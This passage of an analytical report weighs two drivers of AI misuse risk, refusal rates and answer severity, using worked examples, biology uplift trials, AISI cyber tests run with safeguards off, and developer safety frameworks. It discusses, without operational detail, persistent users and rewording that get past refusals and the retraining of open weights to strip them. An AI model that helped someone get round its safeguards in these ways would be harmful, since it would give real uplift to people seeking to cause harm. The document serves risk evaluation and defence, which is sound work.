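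General benchmark scores are a poor substitute for measuring severity. In the same paper, one framework lowered accuracy on graduate-level science questions by 34 percentage points and raised the attack success rate by 70 points, while another raised accuracy by 14 points and left the success rate unchanged. An estimate of the capability effect based on a benchmark could therefore even have the wrong sign.

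The two effects should add up to the total change, apart from rounding. If they don't, the study has probably left out the joint effect or taken p and q from different prompts. A capability effect suggests selection if it has the opposite sign to the change on shared prompts, or if it is large and the old model answered only a handful of requests.

The division is also suspect if changing the judge or the cut-off changes which effect is larger, or if the helpful-only model writes worse answers than the released one on prompts that both answer. The same is true if the interval comes from resampling individual replies instead of whole prompts.

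## What each effect means for misuse risk

Doubling the compliance rate p raises the expected harm score as much as doubling the severity q, but the two can matter very differently to a real user. Almost any refusal stops someone who asks once and gives up. Someone who keeps asking, or who can remove the refusals, is limited mainly by how good the answers are.

### One try compared with fifty

Take two invented models. Model A answers 2% of harmful requests, with an average severity of 0.8. Model B answers 50%, with an average severity of 0.2. For a user who asks once, the expected harm is

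model A: 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016

model B: 0.50 × 0.2 = 0.10

so B looks about six times as dangerous. Now suppose the user can try up to n times and stops at the first answer, and that each try succeeds independently with probability p. The chance that every try fails is (1 − p)ⁿ, which gives

expected harm = q × (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)

| Tries allowed | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.10 |
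| 5 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| 15 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 0.51 | 0.20 |

A overtakes B at the fifteenth try. With enough tries, the user is almost certain to get an answer from either model, so the expected harm depends almost entirely on q. If reasoning training raised B's compliance rate from 0.5 to 1, the expected harm would double for someone who asks once but stay at 0.20 for someone with 50 tries. If training doubled B's severity instead, the expected harm would double for both users.

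The rule that the user stops at the first answer makes model B look safer than it is. A user who made all 50 tries would get about 25 answers and could keep the best one, though picking it out might take more expertise than the user has.

### Why real tries are not independent

Repeating a request tends to get the same response, as Larsen found for most harmful prompts. In the extreme case, model A always answers 2% of requests and never answers the rest. Fifty tries at one request then give an expected harm of 0.016, the same as a single try. If A instead answers 10% of requests on one try in five and never answers the rest, its compliance rate is still 0.02, but 50 tries give an expected harm of about 0.08. An evaluator estimating the risk from persistent users therefore needs to know both the average p and how p varies between requests.

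Dependence between tries can also help the user. Someone who gets a refusal can rephrase the request or switch to another company's model, so later tries may succeed more often than the first. The figure of 0.51 could therefore be too high or too low.

Account monitoring matters because it limits the number of tries. Suppose that each refusal carries a 10% chance that the developer closes the account. The chance of ever getting an answer from model A is then

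0.02 / (1 − 0.98 × 0.90) = 0.17

and the expected harm falls from 0.51 to about 0.14. For model B it falls only from 0.20 to 0.18, which makes B the more dangerous model again. Monitoring does most for a model that refuses often, because each refusal is another chance to notice the user.

OpenAI uses a version of this for GPT-6 Astra, a model it developed in 2026. Accounts it assesses as higher risk get a model that refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests, and OpenAI takes more context into account when monitoring high-risk users. The compliance rate p therefore depends on who is asking, and a single published value may not match the rate for any particular user.

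OpenAI also reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of adversarial cybersecurity tests, compared with 59% for its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement for a single request, but if attempts were independent, a user who made ten would still have a 59% chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once.

### Four kinds of user

#### A casual user

For someone who asks once or twice out of curiosity, anger or hope of easy money, the model's willingness to answer usually matters most. The score for a single try gives p and q equal weight, but p can vary more. Dombrowski and colleagues saw compliance range from below 5% to as much as 95% depending on a model's safeguards, whereas in FUSE the most severe model's answers scored only 12% above the least severe model's. A casual user may also be unable to follow a detailed answer or notice its mistakes, and so may not benefit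 fully from a better one.

Simple offences can be an exception, because anyone can send a scam letter and a more persuasive one helps even an unskilled user. If a model already answers nearly every request of a given kind, as V3 and R1 did in the phishing test by Zhou and colleagues, only the capability effect can raise the risk.

#### A persistent user

The model's capability matters most when someone is willing to keep trying for days, unless the developer limits the number of tries. Safe-completion training helps here because it makes the unsafe answers that do get through less severe.

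Persistent users may also be better at judging the answers they get. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a 2026 review, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from a model than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and evaluate the answers. If so, an improvement in q helps most the users who are least likely to stop at a refusal.

#### Someone running downloadable weights

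When a model's weights are public, a user can run it on private hardware, where the developer can't monitor use or cut off access. The user can also remove the refusals with further training. Once they are removed, p is close to 1 and the expected harm is roughly q, so the risk depends mainly on the model's capability.

The refusal rate at release still matters for people who use the model without retraining it. Reflection, an American developer, reports in the *Beam Model Technical Report* that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests, averaged over conversation turns and kinds of harm. That figure helps in judging the risk from casual users of the original model, but not from someone who has retrained it.

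OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) accepts this reasoning and states that a rigorous assessment of an open release should include testing the ways a malicious user could feasibly modify the model. In OpenAI's worst-case study, Wallace and colleagues concluded that even a modified gpt-oss was less capable than o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level. They also concluded that the release might slightly increase what open models could do in biology but would not substantially advance the frontier. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

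#### An agent with many steps to complete

An *agent* is a model that carries out a task by using software tools, one action after another. Capability matters most for agents because small gains in reliability at each step compound over a task. If a task has 32 steps and the agent completes each with an independent probability of 0.95, it finishes the task 19% of the time. At 0.99 per step, it finishes 72% of the time.

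The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests AI models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and never finished the attack. Claude Mythos Preview averaged six more steps, 22, but that was enough for it to finish in three of its ten attempts.

Real agents can notice an error and recover, so their steps aren't independent. The security firm Irregular tests this ability with scenarios that require planning, adapting and recovering from failures. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate on these scenarios of 59% for Astra and 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also did better on tests with real software and hardware, with a success rate of 39% on hard challenges compared with Sol's 17%. Neither model solved any challenges in the most difficult category.

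Refusals can compound as well. An agent that independently declined 10% of its steps would get through 32 steps without a refusal only 3% of the time. But most steps in a long task look like ordinary computer work, so a model that judges them one at a time may not refuse any. A developer that hosts the agent can compensate by monitoring the task as a whole.

### What an answer adds to a web search

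A severity rating measures how useful an answer is, but uplift also depends on what the user could have done without it. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, measure uplift against publicly available tools, such as a search engine, published papers or online forums, and call it material if it is statistically significant and large enough to matter. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

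Suppose a web search would give the user help worth 0.55 on the severity scale, and the model's answers average 0.60. Writing b for the value of the search, the expected gain from one request is

p × (q − b) = 0.25 × (0.60 − 0.55) = 0.0125

for a model that answers a quarter of requests. An answer that a judge rates as fairly dangerous thus adds almost nothing.

The subtraction also changes how much each effect matters. If training doubles p to 0.50, the gain doubles to 0.025. If training raises q from 0.60 to 0.70, the gain triples to 0.0375, even though severity rises by only a sixth. Small improvements in quality matter most when the model is only slightly better than the alternatives.

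The value of b is usually higher for a specialist than for a novice, and it rises over time because each new open model adds to the tools available to everyone. A hosted model's refusal provides little protection if a downloadable model would give the same help.

### Trials with people

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give some people a model and others only the internet, then compare what they achieve. The main trials published in 2026 found large gains on computer-based biology tasks and much smaller, uncertain gains in laboratory work.

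#### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the largest laboratory trial (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. From June to August 2025, participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks without human guidance. The tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus that laboratories use to carry genes, and measuring RNA.

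The main outcome was whether people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI did, compared with five without it. Success rates did not differ statistically significantly on any individual task either, although the group with AI had the higher rate on four of the five.

The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells. The group with AI succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without it, a statistically significant difference. People with AI also got further through the intermediate steps, with higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

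The trial had little power to detect a difference in the main outcome because so few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey in which 77 forecasters and specialists predicted, on average, 12% and 27%. The actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%, respectively. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This result is compatible with no benefit or a doubling, but probably not a tripling.

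The models' safety classifiers, separate programs that screen for dangerous content, were switched off, so they can't explain the weak result. Inaccurate answers explain part of it. In the DNA task, the AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner but was no more likely to ask for the right ones, because the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. Practical skill also mattered, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

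#### Biology tasks at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) studied 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based tasks. Ten had no science or engineering background and answered written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Each of them typically did one longer task, either with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

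Average accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to over 17% with it. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but 4.16 is an odds ratio. The ratio of the two accuracy rates is closer to 3.5.

| Trial | Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | All three core laboratory tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Hong and colleagues | Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
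| Zhang and colleagues | Virology troubleshooting (VCT) | 27.7% | 5.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Work with high-concern pathogens (HPCT) | 41.3% | 10.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Long virology design task | 53.4% | 58.2% |

On the first two sets of questions from this study, novices with AI also scored higher than specialists without it. The long design task showed no benefit from AI, possibly because the researchers gave every participant the key scientific paper. That supports the point about b, since AI added little once people had the best source.

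On several tests, models working alone scored higher than novices using them. On general molecular biology, the models alone scored 49.2% and novices with AI scored 25.3%. The novices therefore did not get the full benefit of the models' capability, and a test of the model alone would have overstated the uplift.

This study also offers some evidence about models' willingness to answer, because the participants used models with their ordinary safeguards. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of those with AI gave no indication of difficulty overcoming the safeguards. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because some participants may have had difficulty without mentioning it, and many of the questions were ordinary research questions that a model has no clear reason to refuse. But participants could switch between several companies' models, so one cautious model would not have delayed them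 for long.

#### Planning without carrying out the plan

Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, tested whether an AI model helped non-experts plan an attack. Participants had some technical education but no specialist qualification. One group planned with only public tools. Another used the model from the start. A third group planned without the model and then revised the plan with it, so the researchers could measure the model's help with writing a plan separately from its help with improving one. Specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used the model.

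In all four weapons domains, the specialists rated some of the model's instructions as equal to an expert teacher's. But the researchers confirmed material uplift only in the radiological domain. Expert-quality answers therefore don't establish uplift, and a severity rating measures only the quality of the answers.

#### What the trials imply for reasoning training

Participants in the Active Site and computer-based trials mostly used reasoning models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but neither trial had a group using a comparable non-reasoning model. The trials therefore show how much the models helped, but not how much of that help came from reasoning training.

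They do suggest where better answers would matter. When the whole task takes place on a computer, a better answer can directly improve the result. In a laboratory, the result also depends on the user's manual skill and judgment, so the same rise in q may have a smaller effect. In reflections published by METR (2026), an independent evaluator, a researcher on the Active Site trial notes that o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Even so, access to o3 and similar models barely changed how many novices completed the laboratory work.

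All of these results also come from older models. In SecureBio's tests, GPT-5.5 scored nearly twice as high on virology troubleshooting as the novices who used AI. Later models may make fewer of the mistakes that held people back in the DNA task, and people may have become better at using AI.

### Testing ability and safeguards separately

The large developers' safety frameworks treat capability and willingness as separate questions. A developer first assesses what a malicious user could do with a model, then whether the model's safeguards are strong enough for that level of ability.

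OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels: "High", which is enough to amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical", which is enough to open up unprecedented ones. OpenAI commits not to deploy a High model until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. For a Critical model, it also requires such safeguards during development, because the model could do damage before any customer uses it. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was preparing another version of the framework.

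Anthropic (2026) last revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in May, when version 3.3 changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Since February, the policy has also involved publishing reports that quantify the risk across all of Anthropic's deployed models. A refusal rate would reflect only part of the protection that Anthropic planned in 2024 for its more dangerous models, which had four layers: vetting of users who need fewer restrictions, classifiers that screen requests and replies in real time, slower monitoring of finished conversations, and a rapid response to newly discovered ways around the safeguards.

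According to the same page, Anthropic found in 2024 that some of its capability evaluations had left out basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason before it answers. Testing a reasoning-trained model without these techniques could hide the ability that the training added.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also ties deployment decisions to risk thresholds. Gupta and colleagues compared it with the frameworks of Anthropic, Meta and Amazon and found that the four largely share the same criteria: the users are non-experts, the instructions are of expert quality and provide material uplift, and the help is reliable enough to result in a working weapon. But developers differ substantially in how they turn these thresholds into tests, which makes their results hard to compare.

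Assessing ability and refusals separately also lets a developer offer the same ability with different levels of refusal. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests, which OpenAI gave only to vetted defenders. Many defenders had been getting frequent refusals from the standard models. For this version, vetting users provides some of the protection against misuse that refusals provide when a model is open to the public.

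#### The UK institute's test of two OpenAI models

AISI's latest cybersecurity test measured capability alone. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, December 1, 2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI disabled the models' cybersecurity safeguards for the test and states that the results don't reflect performance in public use.

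| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The times and costs come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), which also reports that AISI spent five months building the network and that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations.

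The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. No defenders were trying to stop the models, and a configuration mistake gave them more access at the start than AISI intended. Even so, AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's rating of both models as Critical. OpenAI gives that rating to a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a high-level goal.

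GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on this test, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run. Refusals in OpenAI's adversarial tests also rose, from 59% for Sol to 91.5% for Astra. A casual user is probably less likely to get help from Astra, but someone who got around its safeguards would have a much more capable model. Multiplying the two results would be a mistake because they come from different tasks, and neither shows how much of the change came from reasoning training.

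### The case for putting refusals first

Perhaps most potential misusers of a model are opportunists who have a passing idea, try the nearest tool and lose interest if it doesn't work. If so, the outcome usually depends on the first reply, and a developer gains more by lowering p than by making already-rare answers slightly worse.

The sizes of the two effects also support this view. Yong and Bach saw successful attacks rise from under 5% to at least 60% after reasoning training, and no study has found severity growing by a similar factor. Protecting refusals takes little data, since adding 50 safety examples to the training data largely preserved them in the same study. Making a model less capable of harm, by contrast, usually removes some useful ability too, because knowledge of chemistry or computer networks can be used for both harmful and useful work.

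Refusals can support the other defences because each refusal gives a monitoring system a chance to act. The laboratory trial suggests that a better answer won't by itself turn a novice into a competent biologist. If a lack of practical skill stops most people from causing the gravest biological harms, a further rise in q may add little risk there, whereas a fall in refusals would quickly increase scams, harassment and other common abuses.

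The argument depends on an assumption about people that none of these studies tested. It also relies on the number of attempts as the measure of misuse, but a single success by a determined group could do more harm than thousands of failed scams.

### The case for putting capability first

Refusals only stop people who don't work around them. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it not to refuse, a persistent user of a hosted model may eventually get past its refusals, and people can choose whichever company's model refuses least. The people most likely to cause a catastrophe are also the most likely to try these workarounds. For them, p is close to 1 whatever the developer publishes, so the risk depends on q.

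A loss of refusals is also easier to reverse than a gain in capability. A developer that finds its hosted model too compliant can retrain it or add a filter, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Keeping the most capable models on its own servers helps only until open models catch up. AISI found in 2026 that open models had narrowed their gap with the frontier in cybersecurity, which had been 6 to 10 months in 2025. It cautioned that they might not match the most recent jumps as quickly.

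Refusal rates can give false reassurance. A developer that restores refusals after reasoning training may report the same expected harm score as before, even though the model has become better at answering harmful requests. Tests with safeguards off, like the one on GPT-6 Astra, reveal this increase in ability before someone outside the company finds a way to use it.

This case is strongest for open models and for tasks that an agent can finish alone. It is weaker when the best models stay on company servers, since most people would then have to get past refusals and monitoring to reach the new capability. It is also hard to act on, because developers add reasoning training to get the capability. Putting capability first therefore mostly means deciding who gets access to it and whether to release the weights.

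### What evidence would decide between them

The most useful missing number is how many people keep trying. Suppose that a share f of harmful users make up to 50 independent tries and everyone else asks once. Averaging over both groups, the expected harm is

model A: 0.016 × (1 − f) + 0.51 × f

model B: 0.10 × (1 − f) + 0.20 × f

The two models are equally dangerous when f, the share of harmful users who persist after a refusal, is about 0.21. Below that, model B with its weak refusals is more dangerous, and above it, model A is. Developers could estimate f from their logs by counting how often a refused user stops, rewords the request or comes back later, though the logs wouldn't show who moved to another company's model.

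Counting people is not enough, because persistent users may be attempting worse things. If each persistent user intended ten times as much damage as a casual one, the break-even share would fall to about 2.6%. Investigations of real crimes could help determine how to weight the two groups. They would need to record whether the offender used a model, whether it was hosted or downloaded, how many times it refused before answering, and whether its answers provided anything that a search would not have.

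A trial could measure the two effects on people directly. Researchers would take a model before and after reasoning training and prepare each version with and without refusals. They would randomly assign participants to use one of these four models on a harmless stand-in task, and a comparison group would have only the internet. If participants did much better with the reasoning-trained version even when it refused, capability would deserve more attention. If the two versions gave similar results without refusals, the main danger of reasoning training would be the loss of refusals.

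Such a trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% success rate in Active Site's internet group. It could be smaller if it counted the intermediate steps that each person completes, as Hong and colleagues did, or if it used a computer-based task that more people can finish.
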